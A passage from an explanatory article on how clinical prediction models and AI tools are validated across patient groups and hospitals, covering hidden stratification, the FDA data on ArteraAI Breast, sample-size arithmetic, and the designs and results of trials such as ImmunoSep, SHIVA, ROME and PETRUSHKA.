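The risk wording is acceptable only if the score is calibrated in women like the patient, and the marker wording is acceptable only if it rests on a randomised comparison. Reports should also list the facts the model used, so that a doctor who knows something important that isn't listed, such as a strong family history, can see that the patient may differ from the group the number is based on.

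Dawid quotes a report from violence risk assessment software that gives a person's likelihood as "between 20 and 32 percent", with a best estimate of 26. Such intervals usually describe uncertainty about the frequency in the group, though readers may take them as the range of possible risks for that person. They also don't show how much the number depends on the choice of model. Miller and Blume recommend that developers check how much each patient's prediction changes when they retrain the model, and how often that changes the classification. This matters most for patients close to a treatment threshold, because an equally accurate model might have put them on the other side.

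## Checking a model across groups and hospitals

The statement "of 1,000 women with a score like yours, about 20 develop breast cancer" is reliable for a particular woman only if the model works for women like her and at her hospital. A company that claims its product can tell patients apart should therefore show good discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk, which the AUC measures) and good calibration, both within patient groups and on average. Both results need external validation.

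A model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong within groups, like the smoking and mutation models in the previous section. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, measure such errors as the average gap between outcome and prediction within a group:

δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z]

Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise, ŝ is the predicted risk, and Z = z selects the group. For the smoking model, δ is +0.10 for mutation carriers and −0.10 for everyone else.

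Treatment complicates this check. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of a group will die without a drug. Doctors see the prediction and give the drug, and 30% die. The model then seems to overestimate the risk by 10 points. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare predictions with doubly robust estimates of what would have happened without treatment. In ordinary hospital data, confounding can still distort those estimates.

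### Groups that nobody labelled

Hospitals record sex, so a model is easy to check separately in men and women. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed that a model can fail in a group that its dataset doesn't identify, a problem they called hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case, and a model's average performance mostly reflects the common ones.

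Their main example is a network that detects collapsed lungs, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled which test images showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated patients are in the most danger, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly measured how well the network recognised patients whom doctors had already treated.

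A model that performs well overall can still do worse on one type of case. Another network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all cases but about 7 of the 12 the network missed.

A radiologist found this gap by labelling every fracture by type, but this method finds only the subtypes that someone thinks to label. Looking through a model's errors, as with the chest drains, can reveal subtypes nobody expected but may miss rare ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering the network's features with k-means. For collapsed lungs, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of images showed a drain and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On X-rays of bones and joints, it did not separate the subtypes well.

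### Software that searches for failing groups

Neher and Wolfson's program searches the characteristics that hospitals do record, in four steps:

1. Sort the patients by one characteristic, such as age. Moving from youngest to oldest, track the share of all deaths and the share of all predicted deaths reached so far.
2. Find the largest gap between the two. If patients under 60 account for 20% of the deaths but 35% of the predicted deaths, the gap is 15 points, and the model overestimates younger patients' risk relative to older patients'.
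3. Shuffle the patients' outcomes and predictions 500 times, keeping each outcome with its prediction, to see how large a gap chance would produce.
4. Split the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence, at the point that gives the largest gap, and repeat within each part. Stop when nothing passes a significance threshold corrected for the number of characteristics.

They ran the program on six models that predict death after a heart attack. The models' errors consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Because the program compares shares, it would not detect a model that doubled everyone's predicted risk, so overall calibration needs to be checked separately. Neher and Wolfson also recommend remeasuring each group's error in independent data and checking whether the pattern holds without the smallest groups.

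An audit limited to demographic groups can miss failures in other groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of how Alzheimer's disease will progress, each with a range meant to contain the true value for a stated share of patients. The ranges met that target on average and within groups defined by sex, age, education and race, but they fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups at high clinical risk.

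Sometimes a model is less accurate for patients who share a characteristic that isn't recorded. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for such groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained one network to detect an enlarged heart and used another, trained on everyday pictures and their captions, to convert each X-ray into features. A clustering program then used those features and the first network's scores to sort the X-rays into 15 groups. The researchers fitted the groups on one set of images and measured the first network's accuracy on 22,281 others. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across 17 groups based on recorded details such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

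This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the program grouped the images partly by the network's own scores. In the worst group, the network identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Any model shows this pattern among images that it calls positive. About 61% of the images in this group showed an enlarged heart, so the accuracy of 0.61 is little more than the share of the network's positive calls that were correct, which a hospital could calculate without clustering. Other groups are more informative. In one with many heavy men, the network found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, with an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points. In another with many pacemaker patients, its accuracy was 0.76.

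Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real data, so Bissoto and colleagues checked the groups they found indirectly. When compared with the details on file, the groups matched how the X-ray was taken (from the front or side, for instance) more closely than they matched age, sex or race, and some matched nothing. Next, they added fake vertical lines and a fake hospital tag to copies of the images, putting each mark on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. The program separated all four combinations without being told about the marks, though the marks were deliberately strong signals. Finally, they retrained the network to do better on the group with many pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so chance could explain the gain.

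The groups also changed with the choice of feature network. With a network trained on biomedical images, the gaps in performance were similar, but four of the 15 groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none before. Sepsis subtypes similarly changed with the choice of measurements. The groups are therefore more useful for finding errors than for defining types of patient.

Searches like these can also miss failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation. A slight difference in how a machine takes images might therefore harm accuracy while barely changing the network features that many of these programs search.

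### ArteraAI Breast

Artera, the company behind the prostate cancer models, also makes ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk that a common type of early breast cancer will spread to distant organs within five and ten years. It uses slides of the removed tumour, the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, and classifies each patient as low or high risk. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how Artera validated it.

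The validation covered 1,271 patients at three US sites, but 1,031 of them (81%) came from one site. The other two supplied 186 and 54. The FDA reports results by race and by treatment but not by site, so readers can't tell from them whether the product works equally well at all three.

Overall, the estimated ten-year risk of metastasis was clearly higher in the high-risk category (16.6%, interval 12.8 to 21.5) than in the low-risk category (2.8%, interval 1.6 to 4.7). The risk printed on a patient's report is the frequency observed in these same 1,271 patients, so it matches the validation data by construction. Testing calibration, meaning whether the printed risks are right, would require a new set of patients.

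The ten-year results by race are:

| Patients and category | Number | Metastases | Estimated risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, low risk | 718 | 13 | 2.8% (1.6 to 5.1) |
| White, high risk | 351 | 52 | 20.1% (15.3 to 26.3) |
| African American, low risk | 77 | 2 | 3.2% (0.8 to 12.3) |
| African American, high risk | 63 | 4 | 6.4% (2.4 to 16.1) |
| All others, low risk | 32 | 0 | 0% (0 to 10.7) |
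| All others, high risk | 30 | 1 | 3.3% (0.5 to 21.4) |

The product separates high-risk from low-risk White patients well. Among African American patients, there were only four metastases in one risk group and two in the other, and the intervals overlap almost completely, so the score may work well for these patients or not at all. The FDA notes that in each subgroup, high-risk patients had a higher risk than the subgroup as a whole and low-risk patients a lower one, but this would be true however small the difference between the two risk groups.

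The gap between the two high-risk groups, 20.1% and 6.4%, is harder to dismiss. A rough test based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is some evidence that the same label means a lower risk for African American patients. The evidence is weak because this is one of several comparisons and because each additional metastasis among the 63 patients would have raised their rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

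The length of follow-up also matters. Among the 351 White high-risk patients, 52 had metastases, which is 15%, but their estimated ten-year risk is 20.1%. The estimate is higher because it allows for patients whose follow-up ended early. There must be many of them, since the study included people diagnosed as late as 2019, who can't have ten years of follow-up before 2029. All four metastases among the African American high-risk patients happened in the first five years, so their estimated risk is the same at five years and at ten. The FDA doesn't report how many of these 63 patients were still being followed after year five. If few were, their ten-year estimate is effectively a five-year one. At five years the gap was much smaller, 6.4% for African American patients and 9.7% for White patients, and could easily be due to chance.

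If the gap is real, the model may overrate some feature that is more common in African American patients' tumours, since it put 45% of them in the high-risk category, compared with 33% of White patients. Differences in treatment or a link between race and site could also produce the gap. The development data are of limited help here because three of the six trials that Artera used have no information on race, and in the other three only 432 of 8,062 patients with slides (5%) were Black. A doctor therefore can't give an African American patient with a high-risk result either 16.6% or 6.4% as her ten-year risk.

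In one test by Artera, three laboratories scanned the same 50 samples on five different days, using two types of scanner. On one type, 47 of the 50 samples fell into the same risk category in all 15 scans. One sample close to the cut-off came out as low risk in every scan at one laboratory and high risk in every scan at another. The test measures variation in scanning, but not how the model handles tissue that another hospital has cut and stained.

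### Smaller groups, weaker evidence

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to estimate a risk p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A risk of 6% and a margin of 3 points require 3.84 × 0.0564 / 0.0009, or about 240 patients. For the 63 African American patients in the high-risk category, the margin is wider, about 6 points. They made up 5% of the validation group, so a study with the same mix of patients would need about 4,800 people, all followed for ten years, to include 240 like them. Halving the margin from 3 points to 1.5 would quadruple the size of the study to more than 19,000.

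When a product sorts patients into small, specific groups, the people in each group are more likely to be alike, but each group supplies less evidence. Many audits don't reveal this problem. *KAISEN* (2026) points out that when an audit finds no difference between groups, there may be no difference, the audit may have looked at the wrong characteristics, or the group may have been too small to show anything. The output looks the same in each case, so an audit should state how large a gap it could have detected. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends reporting this, along with any correction for testing many groups. In its example, a broad group of heart patients gave a fairly clear signal, but smaller groups defined by combinations of heart conditions did not.

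Developers can limit false alarms by choosing a few groups in advance for clinical reasons, but this would have missed the patients without chest drains. They can also test the chosen groups first, then search for others and confirm any they find on separate data.

Another approach is to estimate each group's risk partly from the other groups' data, using the same partial pooling that improves estimates from single-patient trials. How far a small group's estimate moves towards the overall figure depends partly on how much the developer assumes groups differ. For the African American high-risk patients, a rough calculation gives a ten-year risk of about 13% if the hazard typically varies between groups by a factor of 1.35, and about 8% if it varies by a factor of 2.7. The validation study contains too few sizeable groups to determine which factor is right. Pooling is still sensible, provided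 the developer reports the assumption.

Hospitals can also test a model on their own patients before using it. Liu and colleagues recommend adapting and monitoring AI tools for each location and over time. Local testing is practical when the outcome comes quickly, as with deaths from sepsis within 28 days. For a ten-year risk of metastasis, a hospital could at first compare only its patients' scores, or the share of patients in each category, with those in the original study. It would have to wait years to learn whether the predicted risks were right.

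As a stopgap, Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients from a group in which the model performs poorly to a specialist instead of relying on the model. The hospital can do this without knowing why the model fails in that group.

### Transfer between trials and hospitals

The best-known test of transfer in psychiatry is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024). It used five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients, to predict who would be in remission from schizophrenia after four weeks. The model had 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. Its balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.50, averaged 0.72 on the patients used to build it and 0.60 in cross-validation within the same trial. On patients from other trials it averaged 0.54, and the model beat chance in only three of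 20 pairings of trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

Chekroud and colleagues gave three possible reasons. Patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data, and outcomes may depend on details such as how a trial recruits patients. A model can't learn the effect of those details from one trial because they are the same for everyone in it.

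Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argued in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that Chekroud and colleagues' result could be explained more simply by the model having too many predictors for the number of patients. They used data from the same archive but kept only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, the balanced accuracy of the same type of model fell from 0.58 to 0.54, the level Chekroud and colleagues had found. Differences between trials can't explain this fall, because the training and test patients came from the same mix of trials.

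A combination of five models, trained on 4,384 patients with 33 predictors, reached 0.63, and it reached 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three trials left out of training. Hieronymus and colleagues call this "far from being clinically useful". If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.68, about 57% of the patients predicted to reach remission would do so, compared with 39% of all patients in those trials. Some of that gain may be trivial, because patients who start near the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it.

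Other studies suggest that modest accuracy can transfer to new patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models built separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. When the researchers tested each model on the other group, balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 64–66%, close to the 62–69% within each group. Accuracy was about the same with only eight or nine variables. Models with higher initial accuracy tend to lose more of it on new patients. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* cites a model whose accuracy fell from 85% to 73% on independent patients.

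Results outside psychiatry are mixed. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists studies that tested their models on outside data. Models using brain scans kept their accuracy. A speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups, and a handwriting and movement model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of training. The score of a model based on molecules in body fluids fell from 0.83 to 0.72. Models using electrical recordings of the brain mostly kept their performance, but four of those studies used the same University of Iowa dataset for testing, so they don't count as four independent confirmations.

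### How often researchers test models elsewhere

Most published models have never been externally validated. In *Alzheimer's disease digital biomarkers multidimensional landscape and AI model scoping review*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined 86 AI models based on signals such as movement, speech and eye tracking. Only two studies included external validation, and three calibrated their models. The average AUC of 0.887 for the 21 Alzheimer's disease models therefore comes almost entirely from the developers' own data.

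Reviews of neighbouring fields found somewhat higher rates of external validation. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* cites a review of 153 uses of machine learning in mental health, of which 13.7% attempted external validation and more than a third trained their models on 150 people or fewer. For dementia prediction models, *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* found external validation in 19 of 112 eligible articles from earlier reviews. After a new search, it included 36 validation studies in total, none from low-income or lower-middle-income countries.

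TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard published in 2024, is meant to make such gaps visible. It replaces a 2015 checklist of 22 items, which *Artificial Intelligence in Rheumatology* says covered study design, data handling, the model, validation and performance. The new version has 27 items and applies to models built with ordinary regression or machine learning. Researchers must describe where the data came from and which patients they included, justify the sample size and explain how they handled missing values. They must report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and if they examined how performance varied between hospitals, they must report that too. They also have to describe any steps they took to make the model fair and state whether the data and code are available to others.

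TRIPOD+AI covers only what researchers report, so a study with no external validation can comply by saying it had none. Researchers have also been slow to adopt such standards. *Digital Biomarkers for Parkinson Disease* reviewed 39 deep-learning studies of freezing of gait, in which patients suddenly can't move their feet. None mentioned following TRIPOD, and five had shared their code.

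## Trials that test a rule for choosing treatment

A model can be accurate in every hospital that tests it without helping patients. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* describes PRIMA-AI, a trial in 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, software in the hospital's record system estimated the chance of losing the kidney within a year. The researchers hoped the estimates would prompt conversations about how to treat patients if the transplant failed. Over 12 months, 39% of patients in the AI group had such a conversation, compared with 40% in usual care. Feedback suggested that users consulted the tool little and inconsistently.

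Doctors who use a prediction may also find that it tells them nothing new or that no better treatment exists. A model's average benefit is the share of patients whose treatment it changes, multiplied by how much the change helps them. If it changes treatment for 10 in 100 patients and raises their survival by 5 percentage points, overall survival rises by half a percentage point. The AUC measures neither the share nor the size of the benefit. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* therefore recommends comparing AI-guided care with usual care, if necessary by imitating a trial with hospital records. In one such comparison, reported by Pkhakadze (2026) in *Key Finding*, decision support from ChatGPT-4o in Kenyan primary care did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

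### What each trial design can show

Suppose a model labels half of all patients positive, and 60% of patients survive without a new drug, whatever their label. The drug might raise survival to 80% in positive patients and do nothing for the others. Or it might raise survival to 80% in all patients, so the label would be useless for choosing treatment. The table shows the gain in survival that three kinds of trial would measure in each case.

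| Who is randomised | Drug helps only positive patients | Drug helps everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, to drug or no drug, with results by label (stratified) | 20 points in positive patients, 0 in negative | 20 points in both |
| Positive patients only, to drug or no drug (enrichment) | 20 points | 20 points |
| Everyone, to model-guided care or usual care without the drug (strategy) | 10 points | 10 points |

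Only the stratified trial distinguishes the two cases, because only it includes negative patients who took the drug. The trial of apalutamide in recurrent prostate cancer had this design. ASTRO quotes the trial's lead researcher, Daniel Spratt, who also led the Artera study, as saying that a larger phase III trial is unlikely because the results were so definitive. Forgoing a larger trial is a bold decision, because this one had 295 men, and the claim that men without luminal B tumours gain nothing rests on only some of them.

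An enrichment trial is much smaller. In the example, it needs about 160 positive patients, found by testing 320, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. It shows whether the drug works in patients with a positive label, but not whether it works better in them than in other patients. The design therefore makes most sense when researchers have strong reasons to think that the drug can't help the others or would harm them.

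A strategy trial tests model-guided care as a whole, including whether doctors follow the model's advice, but the result depends on what usual care is. If usual care gives everyone the drug and the drug helps only positive patients, 70% survive in both groups, and the model's benefit is that half the patients avoid the drug. If the drug instead helps everyone, survival is 10 percentage points lower with model-guided care. When usual care leaves the drug out, a strategy trial can succeed even if the model is worthless. In the right-hand column of the table, doctors who tossed a coin to decide who got the drug would also beat usual care by 10 points.

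Some trials start with everyone and narrow enrolment midway, a design called adaptive enrichment. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the drug's expected effect in all patients. Halfway through, the researchers stop enrolling negative patients if the estimated effect in that group is less than half the expected effect. If the drug does nothing for negative patients, the researchers will stop enrolling them 76% of the time. If the drug has the expected effect in them, the researchers will still stop enrolling them 24% of the time, and the trial will then have too few negative patients to reveal the mistake.

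Narrowing enrolment partway through a trial can also produce more false positives. If researchers pick whichever group looks better halfway, enrol only that group afterwards and analyse all of that group's patients from both halves as usual, a useless drug will appear to help about 4% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. They can avoid the extra false positives by calculating a separate p-value for each half and combining the two with a formula fixed in advance.

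Researchers can also apply a locked model to stored samples from a finished trial, as Spratt and colleagues did with slides from RTOG 9408. This gives the same comparison as a stratified trial without years of waiting, provided the original trial randomised the treatment and kept samples from most patients. However, this method can't show what doctors would do with the result, and the trial's treatments may be out of date. For example, *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2025) lists a radiation dose of 66.6 gray for RTOG 9408 and 79.2 gray for most men in the more recent RTOG 0815.

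### How many patients an interaction takes

The stratified design is the most informative but often the most expensive, because it needs many patients. In a trial with two equal groups of patients, the standard error of the drug's effect within each group is √2 times that for the whole trial. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so the difference between the groups has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients, hence the fourfold figure given earlier.

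In every case in the table below, the drug raises average survival by 10 points, from 60% to 70%. A trial needs about 700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that average effect.

| Gain in positive patients | Gain in negative patients | Difference compared with the average gain | Patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference | Chance of detecting it with 700 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
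| 20 points | 0 | Twice as large | 700 | 80% |
| 15 points | 5 points | Equal | 2,800 | 29% |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | Half as large | 11,300 | 11% |

Detecting a difference in benefit between two groups of patients takes sixteen times as many patients as detecting the average effect, if the difference is half as large as that effect. In the top row, the drug works in one half of patients and not at all in the other, and a trial large enough to detect the average effect can also detect the difference. Researchers therefore have a reasonable chance of finding markers that separate patients this clearly, but will usually miss those that only shift the size of the benefit.

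Detecting a difference in treatment effect between positive and negative patients takes more patients when the two groups are unequal in size. If a share f of patients is positive, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes 1 / (f × (1 − f)) times as many patients as detecting the average effect itself. That is 4 times as many when half are positive and nearly 8 times as many when 15% are.

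### ImmunoSep: two immune states, two drugs

ImmunoSep sorted sepsis patients by two blood measurements instead of clusters. Kotsaki, Pickkers and colleagues (2022) give the rule in *ImmunoSep (Personalised Immunotherapy in Sepsis)*. Patients are classified as having an overactive immune system if they have more than 4,420 nanograms per millilitre of ferritin, an iron-storing protein that rises steeply in severe inflammation. The rule then checks the remaining patients for HLA-DR, a molecule that helps monocytes (a type of white blood cell) alert the rest of the immune system. Those with fewer than 5,000 HLA-DR molecules on each monocyte are classified as having a suppressed immune system, and the others are unclassified.

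*Precision Immunotherapy to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (Giamarellos-Bourboulis, Kotsaki and Kotsamidi, 2025) reports the results of a trial in six countries. Doctors screened 672 patients with pneumonia or a bloodstream infection and randomised 281, and the main analysis covers 276 of them. In the treatment group, patients with an overactive immune system received anakinra, which blocks an inflammatory signal, and those with a suppressed one received interferon gamma, which stimulates immune cells. The control group received placebos. Because one drug goes into a vein and the other under the skin, every patient had both kinds of injection so that neither they nor their doctors could tell which treatment they were getting.

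The main outcome was a fall of at least 1.4 points from a patient's first SOFA score to their average score over days 2 to 9. The SOFA score runs from 0 to 24 and adds up ratings of failure in six organ systems. Of 131 patients on the matched drug, 46 (35.1%) had such a fall, against 26 of 145 (17.9%) on placebo. The difference was 17.2 percentage points (interval 6.8 to 27.2, p = 0.002), or about one extra patient improving for every six treated.

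Deaths did not differ significantly. The Bottom Line's *Immunosep*, a critical appraisal of the trial, gives 28-day mortality as 43.5% with the matched drug and 49.7% with placebo (p = 0.34). By day 90, 68.7% of patients on the matched drug and 67.6% on placebo had died. A rough interval for the 28-day difference runs from 18 percentage points fewer deaths with the matched drug to 6 points more, so a large benefit and a modest harm both remain possible. Detecting a true difference of 6 points would take about 2,000 patients. Kotsaki and colleagues had stated in advance that the trial was too small to show an effect on mortality, but the 90-day figures do not suggest a lasting benefit.

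The evidence that organ function improved is fairly solid but open to question. The planned comparison was of average SOFA scores, but the published one was of how many patients passed a cut-off. More placebo patients had serious chronic illness (52% against 41% by one index), although the result held after adjustment for the severity of illness. The cut-off, a fall of 1.4 points, comes from earlier trials in which such a fall was associated with fewer deaths, but that association was not clear in this trial.

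The trial supports giving these two drugs to patients who meet these two definitions, at least for organ recovery, but it doesn't show that matching the drug to the immune state matters. The table gives the share of patients whose organs improved for each combination of immune state and drug. The patient counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Immune state | Anakinra | Interferon gamma | Placebo |
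|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive | 48% of 25 | Not tried | 17% of 23 |
| Suppressed | Not tried | 32% of 106 | 18% of 122 |
| Unclassified (355 screened patients) | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

The trial would have produced the same numbers if anakinra helped patients in every immune state equally. Kotsaki and colleagues wrote that matched treatment should do better than a "one-size-fits-all immunotherapy approach", but no patients in the trial received one. Nobody has shown that anakinra stops helping below the ferritin cut-off of 4,420, either. Researchers chose that cut-off in an earlier study because it identified the overactive state well.

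Defenders of the design have a strong ethical argument against giving interferon gamma, an immune stimulant, to patients whose immune systems are already overactive. The argument is weaker for anakinra in the unclassified majority, where a randomised comparison with placebo seems acceptable. Defenders can also say that drugs given to all sepsis patients alike have mostly failed, but this is indirect evidence because those trials used other drugs and other patients. The adaptive ARDS trial described earlier avoids the problem by randomising patients of both subtypes to the same two drugs or usual care.

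The result also applies to only some people with sepsis. More than half of those screened were unclassified, and only 48 of the 276 enrolled patients (17%) had the overactive form, though doctors had expected 40%. *Immunotherapy for sepsis* cites critics who want treatment to follow a fuller immune profile than two categories. The Bottom Line lists the limited availability of ferritin and HLA-DR tests among the barriers to wider use. In ImmunoSep, a central laboratory in each country analysed the samples.

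### Matching cancer drugs to mutations

Oncologists have tested matching for longer, and the early results were poor. SHIVA, a French trial reported in *Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy*, screened 741 patients whose advanced cancers had resisted standard treatment. Laboratories profiled a fresh biopsy of each tumour and found that 293 patients (40%) had an alteration matching one of ten drug regimens. The match did not depend on where the cancer had started. The researchers randomised 195 of these patients to the matched drug or to a treatment their doctor chose.

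Patients lived a median of 2.3 months without their cancer progressing on matched drugs and 2.0 months on the doctor's choice. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.88 (interval 0.65 to 1.19). Severe side effects occurred in 43% of patients on matched drugs and 35% of those on the doctor's choice, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers advised against prescribing matched drugs outside their approved uses except in trials.

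SHIVA tested one table matching mutations to drugs, and the table was not very good. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* notes that many of the matches had little biological support and that about 80% of patients got either a single hormonal drug or a drug against one growth pathway, PI3K. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that table than against matching in general. Everyone in the trial had a match (an enrichment design), so even if the drugs had worked, the trial could not have shown whether the match mattered.

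The US trial NCI-MPACT tested this directly. *Preclinical NCI-MPACT* describes how it randomly assigned patients with a relevant mutation to one of four regimens, either one aimed at the affected pathway or one aimed elsewhere, so that any difference between the groups would have to come from the matching. But tumours shrank substantially in only 2% of the 49 patients in the matched group, and a trial in which the drugs barely work can't show much about which patients should get which drug. The design is also hard for patients to accept, because those who learn that their tumour has a targetable mutation don't want the wrong drug. In *SHIVA02 Trial*, du Rusquec, Dupain and colleagues (2026) suggest that this led some to leave NCI-MPACT for targeted drugs elsewhere.

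*Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* (Marchetti, Curigliano and colleagues, 2025) reports the Italian ROME trial, which screened 1,794 patients who had already had one or two courses of treatment. A board of specialists discussed 897 of them and found a suitable matched treatment for 400. The researchers then randomised those 400 to the matched treatment or standard care.

| | Matched treatment | Standard care |
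|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank substantially | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Median time without progression | 3.5 months | 2.8 months |
| Alive without progression at 12 months | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Median survival | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |

In ROME, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.66 (interval 0.53 to 0.82), but for death alone it was 0.92 (0.72 to 1.19). More than half of the standard-care patients switched to matched treatment once their cancer grew, which would hide some of any survival benefit. The trial enrolled patients earlier in their illness than SHIVA did and had better drugs available. About 45% of patients had a recommendation that included immunotherapy.

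Marchetti and colleagues call ROME the strongest evidence so far for using specialist boards, but the trial can't isolate the boards' contribution because they reviewed every patient before randomisation. It compares the treatments they picked with standard care, and a simple list of mutations and drugs might have led to most of the same choices. For the 135 patients whose tumours had many mutations but lacked a particular DNA repair defect, the trial also can't separate the benefit of matching from the benefit of immunotherapy itself, because it didn't randomise patients with few mutations to the same drugs.

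SHIVA02, the successor to SHIVA, replaced the control group with a comparison within each patient. Patients first had standard treatment and then, once the cancer grew, a matched drug. The researchers divided the time to progression on the matched drug by the time to progression on standard treatment. Only 34 of 263 patients reached the second step and could be analysed. The ratio was above 1.3 in 11 of them (32%), and du Rusquec and colleagues conclude that these patients benefited.

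That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ratio also varies by chance. Suppose both treatments are equally good, the cancer progresses at a constant rate, and a patient's two times are unrelated. The second time will then be more than 1.3 times the first in 1 / (1 + 1.3), or 43%, of patients. Real times are partly related, which lowers that figure, but useless matching could still easily produce 32%. The median ratio was 0.83, so the typical patient did slightly worse on the matched drug. Data from the original SHIVA trial show the same weakness. *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients* reports that 37% of patients who switched from the doctor's choice to a matched drug had a ratio above 1.3, and so did 61% of those who switched the other way.

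### Randomised trials of AI-guided treatment

*Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, a 2026 review, recommends using only in research any algorithm that chooses treatments, until stratified or randomised studies show that patients do better. A few such trials have now finished, and most are strategy trials.

PETRUSHKA is a web tool for choosing an antidepressant. Its prediction models were trained on past trials and health records, and it also asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid (*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*). It returns a ranked list for doctor and patient to discuss. Researchers randomised 520 adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to the tool or usual care (HCPLive, *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation*). Patients in the PETRUSHKA group were 40% less likely to stop their drug within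 eight weeks, according to Pye (2026), *AI tool cuts antidepressant drop-out rates by 40%, trial finds*.

At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group also scored better for depression and anxiety. The anxiety difference was 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 21 (interval 0.5 to 2.3), but only 259 patients, about half, had an anxiety score by then. If patients who felt no better were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison would be misleading. *A decision support system to personalize antidepressant treatment* (2026), the trial's report, warns that the missing data and the lack of double blinding limit the results. The University of Oxford (2026) announcement omits this caution and calls the trial the first proof that a mental health prediction tool works.

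The trial can't show whether the predictions helped. People may stay on a drug longer because somebody asked what they could tolerate, and a paper questionnaire could do that. A third group of patients, whose doctors saw the preferences but not the predictions, would have separated the two effects. This uncertainty matters little to a doctor deciding whether to use PETRUSHKA as it is, but a great deal to a company that wants to claim its model predicts who benefits from which antidepressant.

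Genetic tests for choosing antidepressants have a mixed record too. *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial in which gene-guided prescribing did not improve symptoms after three months, but more of the gene-guided patients were in remission after six months. A late benefit is possible, since many patients try more than one drug. But because the six-month result differs from the three-month result, it needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

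The TAILORED-AF trial randomised 370 people with persistent atrial fibrillation. Everyone had the standard procedure, in which doctors scar the tissue around the veins from the lungs to block faulty electrical signals. In one group, doctors also treated further areas of the heart marked by AI software. MedPath's *AI guided ablation shows superior results in treating persistent atrial fibrillation* reports success rates of 88% with the AI-guided procedure and 70% without it. This is a large benefit, but the AI-guided group also had more tissue treated. To show that the software's choice of areas contributed to the benefit, researchers would have to compare it with a similar amount of extra treatment guided by a doctor's judgement.

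Other trials will take longer. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes TRANSFORM, which is randomising people to ordinary care based on risk factors or to care whose intensity depends on AI analysis of the plaque in their heart arteries. PROSTATE-IQ uses Artera's test in men whose prostate cancer has come back after surgery. The test sorts the men by risk to guide the choice between standard hormone therapy and apalutamide alone, and the trial enrolled its first patient in early 2025 (Clarke, 2025, *Phase 3 trial launches ArteraAI Prostate Test for treatment selection*).

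### ASTuTE: does the test change decisions?

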